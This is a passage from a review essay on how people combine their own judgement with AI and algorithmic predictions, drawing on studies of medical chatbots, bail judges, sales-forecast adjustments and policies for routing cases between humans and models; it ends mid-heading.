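People without medical training might gain more from a chatbot because they have less knowledge of their own. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use. Each person read descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache on a night out, then named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses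 of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

Given the whole description, the models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

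Because the researchers kept the conversations, they could see where the information got lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred before the model answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user added more later in only 7 of those 16. Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar terms, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

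The rest of the loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than a random pick from those suggestions. In the terms used for measuring reliance, this looks like a discrimination loss.

The three models date from 2024. A co-author of the study writes in *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* (Business Standard) that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. A newer model might ask better follow-up questions, which would reduce the first loss more than the second.

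These trials are also limited in what they can show about combining information, because the people had no information about the patient that the model lacked. Bean and colleagues gave the model alone everything the participants knew about the patient, and Goh and colleagues did the same with their doctors' cases. The people could add only their own knowledge and reasoning. A real patient knows how the pain feels and what happened last week, and a real doctor can see the patient. In theory, this private information is the main reason to keep a person involved, and trials with written cases leave it out.

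### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial have information the algorithm lacks, because they see the defendant and hear the lawyers. They often override the algorithm's recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether these overrides make use of that information, using cases in a US city from October 2016 onwards.

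Only released defendants can commit misconduct before trial, such as missing a court date, so the outcomes for detained defendants are unknown, as they are for patients who never have a biopsy. Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods for this problem, which rely on circumstances that resemble a random experiment. In courts, these methods usually rely on similar cases reaching different judges more or less by chance.

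Suppose, as a simplified example, that two judges each see 100 defendants with the same risk score. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 commit misconduct, and the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 do. The lenient judge's extra 30 releases led to 12 more cases of misconduct. If that rate held for the last 10 defendants, releasing all 100 would lead to about 22 cases. A judge who detained 40 of the 100 at random should then see about 13 cases among the 60 released. The strict judge saw only 6, and so must know something about the defendants that the score leaves out. A strict judge who saw 13 would be overriding the score no better than chance.

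In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. They also found that the other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The success of some judges suggests that courtrooms contain useful information that the algorithm lacks. The other judges either missed this information or made mistakes that cancelled its benefit, such as giving weight to impressions that predict nothing. Meehl expected something close to this from people who are free to make exceptions.

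Some overrides may serve other purposes, however. A judge might accept a higher risk of misconduct and release a defendant who needs to care for a child, which would look like an error in a study that measured only misconduct. Judges may also consider how others will see a decision. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. These results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because the judge would face less blame if the defendant reoffends.

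*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges presumably didn't have better information during those few weeks, so how often they override an algorithm depends partly on public pressure.

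### Officials who hardly override at all

US immigration officers may have made the opposite mistake, deferring too much to a risk assessment tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. Officers who had been judging each case independently should then have overridden it far more often, because it now recommended detaining people it would previously have recommended releasing. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and that their supervisors became more likely to reverse their decisions to release.

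This shows that a human check can fail when the tool changes, which is when it would be most useful. It doesn't prove that the officers had stopped thinking, because they may have read the change as a new policy they had to follow.

The evidence is more favourable in child welfare, where researchers have found signs that caseworkers' overrides of a risk score can improve accuracy and reduce racial disparities. This may be because caseworkers have information about a family that the records lack, but the bail judges also had extra information and most of them gained nothing from it. The field studies therefore support few general conclusions except that the value of an override depends on who makes it and under what pressures.

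### Who and what researchers have hardly studied

This evidence includes few patients with real symptoms. Bean and colleagues' participants imagined being ill. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) recruited people preparing for real appointments, but gave all of them some kind of AI assistant, so it can't show how they would have done alone. Both meta-analyses included only papers in English. Researchers have studied bail judges far more than officials who decide on benefits, visas or the care of children.

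The stakes in most experiments were low. The doctors in the trials by Goh, Chanda and Cusacovich faced no risk of harming a patient or being sued. They might follow a chatbot more readily or less carefully than they would on a ward. The bail studies involve real consequences, but they measure misconduct much better than the harm done by needless detention.

Most trials also last only an hour or a few sessions, which is too short for people to learn when a model fails or to lose skills they no longer practise. Goldsmith-Pinkham's two-year study of radiologists is a rare exception, but it couldn't separate learning from habit. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends experimental designs to address this problem. Suppliers now replace models within months, so a study long enough to observe learning may also need to follow people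 through several changes of model.

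## Rules a person can follow

The doctors and judges in these studies mostly decided case by case how much to rely on the model, and many of them would have done better with a fixed rule. But calculating the optimal weights requires past cases with known outcomes, and calculating the robust weights requires a lower limit on how closely the model's predictions follow the truth. People who have neither can use simpler rules.

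### Averaging the two estimates

One simple rule is to give each source half the weight. If the hospital manager expects 110 emergency patients and the model predicts 100, the average is 105. When the typical errors are 10 and 8 patients and are independent, the average has an error of 6.40, barely above the 6.25 that the best weights achieve. The loss is small because the squared error changes slowly near the best weight. If w is the weight on the model and w* is the best weight, the squared error is

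lowest possible squared error + (w − w*)² × D,

where D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. A weight that misses by 0.1 adds only 1% of D.

Weights estimated from past cases are also inaccurate. If the errors are normally distributed and the manager estimates the weight by regression from n past days, the squared error is on average above the minimum by a fraction of 1/(n − 2). With 12 past days it is 10% above the minimum, while averaging the two forecasts gives a squared error only 5% above it. The table shows how many past days the manager needs before estimated weights can be expected to do better than the simple average. The manager's typical error is 10 throughout, and the errors are independent.

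| Model's typical error | Best weight on the model | Lowest possible error | Error of the average | Past days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.55 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 92 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 22 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3 |

The closer the two sources are in accuracy, the more data it takes to improve on equal weights. The table also assumes that neither source's accuracy changes. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) suggests that this assumption often fails for data that unfold over time. Some weights would have improved past forecasts, but nobody could have estimated them in advance because the relationships keep changing.

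Averaging is less accurate than using the better source alone when the other source is much worse. In the last row, the model alone has an error of 4.0 and the average has an error of 5.4. If the errors are independent, the average beats the more accurate source only when the other source's typical error is less than 1.73 times as large. That limit falls to 1.30 when the error correlation is 0.5 and to 1.11 when it is 0.8. Even so, someone who doesn't know which source is worse can average the two to avoid relying on the worse one alone.

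The best-known test of the rule is Blattberg and Hoch's *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). They studied five business forecasting situations, and in all five a combination of a simple statistical model and a manager was more accurate than either alone. On average, the combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09 over the better of the two. This was a 16% gain, so the better source must have explained a little over half the variation. These figures come from cross-validated models, which suggests that the weights were fitted to data. Blattberg and Hoch assessed "50% model + 50% manager" separately, as a rule of thumb. Their main result therefore supports combining the two sources more directly than it supports weighting them equally.

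The averaging rule is meant for a forecast the manager made without seeing the model's. If a manager lowers a forecast from 110 to 107 after seeing the model's prediction of 100, averaging 107 with 100 gives 103.5. The model then has a weight of 0.65 instead of 0.5. The rule also suits quantities better than probabilities, because the right combined probability can be higher than both estimates.

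### Adjusting only for what the model lacks

An average gives the prediction the same weight whether or not the person knows something important that the model doesn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to combine predictions in this way without being told to, and call it naive advice weighting. The person's final answer is

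w × (model's prediction) + (1 − w) × (own prediction),

with the same w in every case.

In a simplified version of the hospital example, the model makes the best possible use of the hospital's records and predicts A. The manager predicts A + u + P, where u is the manager's error in interpreting the same records and P is the effect of facts that only the manager knows. The best answer is A + P, but a manager who naively gives the model a weight of w answers A + (1 − w)(u + P). The table uses w = 0.6. On the second day, the manager knows about a marathon that will bring in 30 extra patients.

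| | Model | Manager alone | Naive weighting | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 110 | 104 | 100 |
| Marathon day | 100 | 140 | 116 | 130 |

The manager gives the model too little weight on the ordinary day and too much on the day of the marathon. The right weight is 1 on the ordinary day and 0.25 on the day of the marathon, so no constant weight is right on both.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which participants predicted the demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend towards a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how it turned those inputs into a prediction. In a third, the researchers tried to stop participants from averaging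 and have them depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and the error fell by 34%. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so comparing them gives only a rough estimate of how much the instruction adds to knowing the inputs.

Asking people for an adjustment instead of a complete forecast also avoids the random error they add when they interpret the public facts again. Suppose private facts shift patient numbers with a variance of 100. Inconsistency adds error with a variance of 100 to the manager's interpretation of the records and 25 to the manager's judgement of the private facts. A computer that makes the best use of the manager's complete forecast has a squared error of 56, compared with 20 if the manager reports only the adjustment for private facts.

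Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* that the advantage of asking for the adjustment grows as people use public information less consistently and shrinks as they use private information less consistently. The advantage disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster, because an algorithm can subtract the public part of the forecast exactly. Their experiments with students and paid online workers supported these predictions.

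On an ordinary day, averaging gives 105 and the adjustment rule gives 100. The adjustment rule is better if the model already makes the best use of the records. If it doesn't, the manager's interpretation of them may contain useful information, and averaging keeps some of it.

The adjustment rule also requires the person to separate private facts from shared ones, which is easy for a marathon but hard for an X-ray. The 227 radiologists knew that their model used only the image, and its predictions still didn't improve their accuracy on average. Most of what a radiologist knows about a case comes from the same image, and a list of the model's inputs doesn't show which features of the image it has already taken into account. A fact that seems private can also be partly shared. If the marathon takes place on the same Sunday every year and the model uses the date, the prediction may already include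 some of the extra patients, and the manager should add fewer than 30.

### Overriding only for large, specific reasons

Meehl's broken leg is the extreme case of a fact that the model lacks. Sales forecasting provides much more evidence on ordinary overrides, because planners routinely change the forecasts that software produces. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a drug maker, a food maker, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, smaller ones often reduced accuracy, and upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

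In the 2006 version of the study, the manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts, while the retailer's changed 8% in one product group and 14% in another. Fildes and colleagues checked how often planners had adjusted the software's forecast in the direction of actual sales. They called an adjustment large if it was above the median for adjustments in the same direction at the same company.

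| Share of adjustments in the right direction | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small, upward | 55% | 36% |
| Large, upward | 74% | 61% |
| Small, downward | 63% | 77% |
| Large, downward | 79% | 82% |

Fildes and colleagues interpret the size of a planner's change as a sign of how reliable the planner's information was. They think planners make large changes only when they have good evidence, and small ones when they don't. This is plausible, but they did not measure reliability directly.

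An adjustment in the right direction can still do harm if it goes too far. Of the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 34% were in the wrong direction and 32% were in the right direction but too large. For downward adjustments, the figures were 28% and 25%. The planners were therefore too optimistic, raising forecasts too much and often lowering them too little. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, think enthusiasm from colleagues in sales and marketing contributes to this optimism.

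For the manufacturers, the median error of upward-adjusted forecasts fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, but the mean error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%. A typical upward adjustment helped slightly, but a minority of very bad ones outweighed the benefit. Forecasts that are too high can also raise the mean more than those that are too low, because a forecast can't be more than 100% too low but can be 300% too high. Downward adjustments reduced both the median error, from 20.7% to 15.7%, and the mean, from 46.9% to 26.6%.

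Fildes and Goodwin report that the manufacturers' adjustments improved the mean error by 3.6 percentage points, and that the gain would have been over 20 points if planners could only adjust downwards. The 20-point figure appears to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. Spread over all the adjusted forecasts, the published averages imply a gain of about 9 points. A ban on upward adjustments would stop planners from raising forecasts to allow for promotions, and Fildes and Goodwin don't consider it realistic for most companies.

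Measured against sales, the retailer's results were far worse, with upward adjustments doubling the mean error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock to hold rather than how much would sell. Like the number of beds a hospital prepares, that figure should be above expected demand if running out is worse than overstocking. The planners never defined which quantity they were forecasting, so sales aren't a fair test of their adjustments.

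### Testing rules on later forecasts

Fildes and colleagues also tested several ways of correcting the adjustments, using roughly the most recent fifth of each company's data, which they had set aside. Halving an adjustment is the same as averaging the planner's forecast with the software's. They estimated the weights with a separate regression for each company and direction of adjustment, fitted to the earlier data. The table gives median errors.

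| | Software alone | Planner's adjustment | Adjustment halved | Smaller half of adjustments cancelled | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Retailer, upward | 26.1% | 41.8% | 31.1% | 35.6% | 21.1% |
| Retailer, downward | 28.0% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 21.3% | 11.8% |

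Halving the upward adjustments, which were often too large, helped. Halving made the retailer's downward adjustments worse, because many of them were already too small. For the manufacturers' downward adjustments, it reduced the median error, but Fildes and colleagues attribute this to one of the three companies. They also report that it raised the mean error for these adjustments from 29.8% to 49.3%. The 49.3% can't be right if every method was scored on the same forecasts. Halving an adjustment averages the model's forecast with the adjusted one, and that average can't have a mean error above the midpoint of the two forecasts' mean errors, which is 41.2%.

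Cancelling the smaller adjustments did not reliably improve accuracy. It slightly increased the median error of downward-adjusted forecasts and raised the manufacturers' mean error even for upward-adjusted ones. Small adjustments are often wrong, but each one adds little error, and small downward ones were right more often than not. The main reason to avoid them is that they take time. Fildes and Goodwin report that the drug company alone spent about 80 person-hours a month in forecast review meetings.

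The estimated weights, each based on hundreds of past adjustments, did best overall. This fits the earlier calculation, in which estimated weights do better than equal ones once there are enough cases. The estimated weights helped most where the planners' own weighting was worst, as with the retailer's upward adjustments.

Planners' private information looks less useful in a later analysis. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) applied one method to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, particularly when large. Correcting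 the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them.

Overrides have done better in economics. *Man vs. Model?* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared models' economic forecasts before and after experts adjusted them. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, though with significant exceptions.

Some of the planners' adjustments may also have corrected for poor software. The retailer's system was less accurate than a forecast that repeated the previous figure. A planner can improve on such a system without any private information, so the value of the rule against unexplained overrides depends on how accurate the model is.

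Fildes and Goodwin advise planners to record an explicit reason whenever they adjust a forecast, but did not test this advice. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded reasons, but none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Reasons are also easy to invent. In an example they take from Nassim Taleb, a news channel used the capture of Saddam Hussein to explain a rise in the price of US Treasury bonds, and half an hour later to explain a fall. A useful reason would therefore have to be a specific fact, such as a promotion planned for next month, with an estimate of its effect based on similar past events.

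Feedback may not be enough to stop people from adjusting forecasts. Fildes and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants kept making adjustments even though a display showed that these were making them less accurate and costing them money.

### Writing down an estimate before seeing the prediction

Writing down an estimate before seeing the model's prediction preserves the person's own evidence and creates the records needed to estimate later how much weight to give the person and the model. But people stay close to an answer they have already given.

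Which order is better depends on how seeing the prediction affects the person's judgement. In the 10-and-8 example, a manager who writes down an estimate first and then gives the model a weight of only 0.3 has an error of 7.4 if the errors are independent. If seeing the prediction first led the manager to give it a weight of 0.7 and the errors stayed independent, the error would be 6.4. But if seeing it first also raised the error correlation to 0.8, the error would be 8.2, which is worse than using the model alone.

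In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 27 US physicians to see a chatbot's analysis before giving their own, and 43 to answer first with conventional resources and then consult the chatbot. The physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The chatbot was GPT-4 with instructions designed for working with a doctor. In both groups, it then compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed.

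| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician first, then chatbot | 82% |
| Chatbot first, then physician | 85% |
| Chatbot alone | 87% |

After adjusting for differences between cases and physicians, the chatbot-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the physician-first group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points, so it can't rule out a smaller one in either direction. The chatbot-first group did 8.9% better (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. This is evidence against answering before seeing the chatbot's answer, although it covers only part of the score.

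The 75% score comes from the physician-first group's first answers, before they consulted the chatbot. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any benefit of looking at the case again. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The order also affected the chatbot. Physicians who answered first then pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the chatbot's analysis, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the chatbot did. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the chatbot anchoring on the physician. Agreement between the two is then weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, because the second opinion partly repeats the first. Everett and colleagues made this comparison after the trial and describe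 the whole study as exploratory.

A simple solution to this problem, which the trial didn't test, is for the physician to write down an answer privately, give the chatbot only the facts of the case, and then compare the two answers. That way, neither answer influences the other. The physician may still cling to their own answer, but a fixed rule for combining the two, such as averaging numerical estimates, prevents this. The re-arrest experiment found no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders either, so the argument for answering first rests mainly on theory and on the value of the records.

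### A step-by-step procedure

The steps below apply to a numerical estimate. For a probability, Bayes' rule should replace the averaging in step 5, with an allowance for any information that the person and the model share. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but not the whole sequence.

| Step | Tested or derived |
|---|---|
| 1. Find out which facts the model uses. | Tested in an online experiment on predicting demand, where it reduced error by 25%. It may help less when both sources interpret the same image. |
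| 2. Write down an estimate before seeing the prediction, and don't show it to a chatbot until the chatbot has answered. | Derived. Trials of who answers first found no clear overall difference, and one favoured the chatbot going first for diagnosis and next steps. |
| 3. If a specific fact is missing from the model, start from the prediction and change it only by the likely effect of that fact. | Tested in an online experiment, where it reduced error by 34%. |
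| 4. If the change is in the hoped-for direction, make it smaller. | Tested by halving upward adjustments to past sales forecasts. Derived for other fields. |
| 5. If no such fact comes to mind, average the written estimate with the prediction when the two sources are about equally accurate. If one has errors more than about 1.7 times as large, use the other alone, and do so sooner if their errors are related. | Combining the two is tested in business forecasting. The cut-off is derived. |
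| 6. Record the estimate, the prediction, the reason for any change and the outcome. Replace the average with estimated weights once there are enough similar cases. | Estimated weights are tested on past sales forecasts. Recording reasons is untested advice. |

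## Who should decide, and what the person should be shown

A hospital doesn't have to rely on its doctors to follow such rules. It can let the model decide some cases, give the rest to doctors, and choose how much of the model's output the doctors see. The best arrangement depends on how people actually use predictions, including the mistakes they make. For the radiologists, the calculated policy gave most cases to either a radiologist or the model alone, but calculating it required data on several kinds of display. The precision thresholds above which the model should decide relied on a theory of what people get wrong, in this case double counting. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need such data or such a theory.

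### A curve of human accuracy

The method applies to yes-or-no questions and a model with calibrated probabilities. It starts from a function V(x), the share of cases that people classify correctly when they see a prediction of x. Researchers can estimate it by showing people predictions and recording how often they are right at each probability. V(x) reflects people's own evidence, biases and effort, so the designer doesn't have to measure these separately.

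If the model decides alone, its accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best attainable accuracy at each probability is therefore

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

The model should decide wherever V(x) is the smaller number. An ideal user would never be less accurate than the prediction they see, so the designer would leave every case to them.

For the remaining cases, the designer chooses between showing the exact prediction and showing something vaguer. Suppose the model gives half of a group of cases a probability of 40% and the other half 60%. Showing the exact figures gives an accuracy halfway between V(0.4) and V(0.6), while telling people only that the probability is 50% gives V(0.5). If V is convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards, the exact figures are at least as good. If the curve bends downwards somewhere, perhaps because people stop checking once the prediction seems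 fairly certain, the vaguer message can be better. The designer can search all such policies using only V and the distribution of the model's predictions.

This search assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the message conveys. The wording must not matter, and a message of "50%" must have the same effect whether the model gave 50% to every case that gets this message or gave 10% to half of them and 90% to the other half.

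### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on short factual statements from Wikipedia, of which 65.4% were true. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access and recalibrated its probabilities. In July 2024, they asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge 30 statements each, showing them the model's probability that each statement was true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer. More accurate probability estimates also gave them a better chance of winning $20.

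Participants were right about 73.5% of the statements, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the model. But the two were accurate on different statements:

| Probability shown | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 65% | 67% | 65% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the model when its predicted probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The curve was close to convex, so the best policy under the method was to automate the cases where the model was confident and give people the rest, along with the model's exact prediction.

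In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy. The table compares the results with the accuracy predicted from the first stage. Human time is the average over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
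| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see exact predictions | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest without predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Model decides confident cases, people decide the rest with predictions | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The last policy was the most accurate, at 1.6 percentage points above the model alone. People decided a little under half of the statements, so they were about 3.5 points more accurate than the model on those.

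Showing people the prediction accounted for very little of this improvement. The last two policies differ by 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant, and the published test implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7. The curve is almost flat between 40% and 67%, so learning that the model gives 60% instead of 50% hardly helps a person do better. The version without predictions also took less of people's time because it automated a slightly wider range of cases. Predictions helped much more when people had to decide every case, raising accuracy by 3.5 points. Three rough probabilities worked as well as exact ones.

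The researchers also calculated how the policy would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, it classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. The best policy would still have people decide 13.9% of the statements, but would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points. If people decided every statement while seeing the model's predictions, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. No participants worked with this model, so these figures assume that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

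### Overconfidence and effort

When the model was confident, people were less accurate than it was because they adjusted their judgements too little towards its predictions. They may have trusted the model too little or themselves too much. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated people's own evidence from the statements they judged without predictions, then examined how people combined similar evidence with a prediction.

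Most of the problem was overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. The researchers calculated that ideal use of both people's own evidence and the model's prediction would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only people's excessive trust in their own evidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their neglect of the model would have raised it by 0.1. The researchers had not originally planned this analysis, and it assumes that a single number can summarise each person's evidence and that everyone combines that evidence with the prediction in the same way.

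In the equation describing how people updated their beliefs, the radiologists gave their own evidence slightly less than its full weight of 1 and the prediction far less, while the fact-checkers gave their own evidence 1.6 and the prediction 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves. The contrast may be smaller than it seems, because correcting the radiologists' reports for miscalibration made the weights on their own evidence and the prediction almost equal.

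People also made less effort when the model was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model gave it a probability of 100% rather than 50%. The effect on the quality of their own evidence was small. Their own evidence alone would have given the right answer 2.7 points less often for statements the model rated under 25% likely to be true. Across all statements, the difference was 0.1 points.

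Exaggerating predictions to overcome people's stubbornness would help only if people took the displayed figures at face value. A designer might, for example, show 100% whenever the true figure is at least 75%. If people believed the figures, the best exaggeration would give an accuracy of 74.7%, nearly as good as automating the confident cases. Once they learned what the figures meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for honest predictions, because exaggeration hides the difference between 75% and 99%.

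### When the two sources share evidence

The method's key assumption generally fails when people's evidence is related to the model's. Agarwal and colleagues give an extreme example in which the person and the model have identical evidence. If the model's probability is exactly 50%, the person knows nothing more and is right half the time. Suppose instead they are told that the model's probability is either 0% or 100%, with equal chances. The average is still 50%, but they can work out which it is from their own evidence, so they are always right. The person's accuracy therefore differs between the two cases, although x is the same.

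The experiment had a mild version of this problem. People's estimates correlated with the model's at 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. People also found the statements on which the model was confident slightly easier. That probably explains why people without predictions scored 68.9% rather than the 67.3% the method had predicted.

The researchers' main reply is that the method still worked. Every policy came within 1.6 points of its predicted accuracy, and the method ranked the important differences correctly. If the two sources had shared all their evidence, people without predictions should have scored 73.5%, so the data are much closer to independence. The researchers also show that their policy stays optimal under a weaker assumption. This assumption allows accuracy to depend on the whole range of predictions behind a message, and requires only that people do at least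 as well on average with exact predictions as with vaguer ones.

This reply is convincing for fact-checking but less so for radiology, where the person and the model read the same image. If people double count shared evidence, hiding the prediction can be better than showing it, as it was for some of the radiologists' cases. V alone may not reveal this. The curve comes from people who saw predictions, so it directly measures how well they do with an exact prediction on each case. Only estimates of what they would do with less information depend on the key assumption. A hospital could therefore use the curve to choose between automating a case and showing the prediction, but it should test separately how doctors do without the prediction.

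### Learning to defer

Computer scientists often approach the same problem through learning to defer, in which a computer learns which cases to keep for the model and which to pass to a person. Let r(X) be 1 if the system passes a case with recorded facts X to the person, and 0 if it keeps the case. The system chooses r and the model m to minimise

E[(1 − r(X)) × loss(Y, m(X)) + r(X) × loss(Y, h)],

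where Y is the true state and h is the person's answer. The first term is the loss on cases the model keeps, and the second is the loss on cases the person decides.

The best routing rule gives each case to whichever of the model or the person has the lower expected loss on cases with the same recorded facts. If every mistake is equally bad, the system should pass a case to the person when their chance of being right is higher than the probability the model gives its most likely answer. For example, if the model gives a patient a 70% chance of being healthy and doctors are right about 80% of patients with similar records, the doctor should decide. If the doctor's time is costly, the doctor's advantage has to be larger than that cost.

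In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag develop a way to train the model and the routing rule together. Training can then fit a small model mainly to the cases it will decide, rather than those a person will decide. The routing rule can also use any recorded fact, such as the patient's age or the quality of a scan, so it can pick out cases that people judge well, even among cases to which the model gives the same probability.

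The standard approach makes the doubtful assumption that a person's accuracy on a given type of case doesn't depend on which other cases the system sends them. A doctor who knows that the model has taken the easy cases may become more suspicious of the others, or tired of seeing only difficult ones. The share of ill patients among those the doctor sees will also change.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate how much this could matter in fact-checking. Suppose the model automatically accepts a statement as true when it puts the probability above 58%, and people judge the rest without seeing predictions. The fixed-accuracy approach, which uses people's past accuracy on those statements, predicts that they will get 61.2% right. The V curve predicts 65.3%, because people would learn that fewer of the statements they see are true. The researchers didn't test this policy.

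They compared the two approaches on the policy with three rough probabilities. For the lowest and highest of the three, the fixed-accuracy approach predicted accuracies of 61% and 74%, the V curve predicted 73% and 79%, and people scored 73% and 78%. However, the fixed-accuracy figures came from people who had seen no predictions, so the comparison is stronger evidence that information changes accuracy than that routing does.

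### Showing the prediction only when it should help

A system can also leave every decision to the person and learn when to show them a prediction. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 online participants, who estimated the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. For each defendant, participants first gave their own estimate. The system then showed the algorithm's estimate only if it predicted, from the case and the participant's answer, that the algorithm was likely to be more accurate. Scores are 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better.

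| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score | Share of advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 74% |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.825 | 72% |

The learned rule did better than always showing the estimate. Participants accepted advice far more often when they saw it only sometimes, even when the computer chose the occasions at random. Noti and Chen had suspected that people discount advice that appears every time.

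The practical gain is less impressive. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, higher than participants with the learned rule. In the full dataset, 29.8% of defendants violated their terms. If the test cases had the same rate, predicting a 30% risk for every defendant would also have scored higher than those participants, at about 0.79. The last row of the table is an upper limit that no real system can reach, because it uses the actual outcomes.

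### Confidence that fits the person's own

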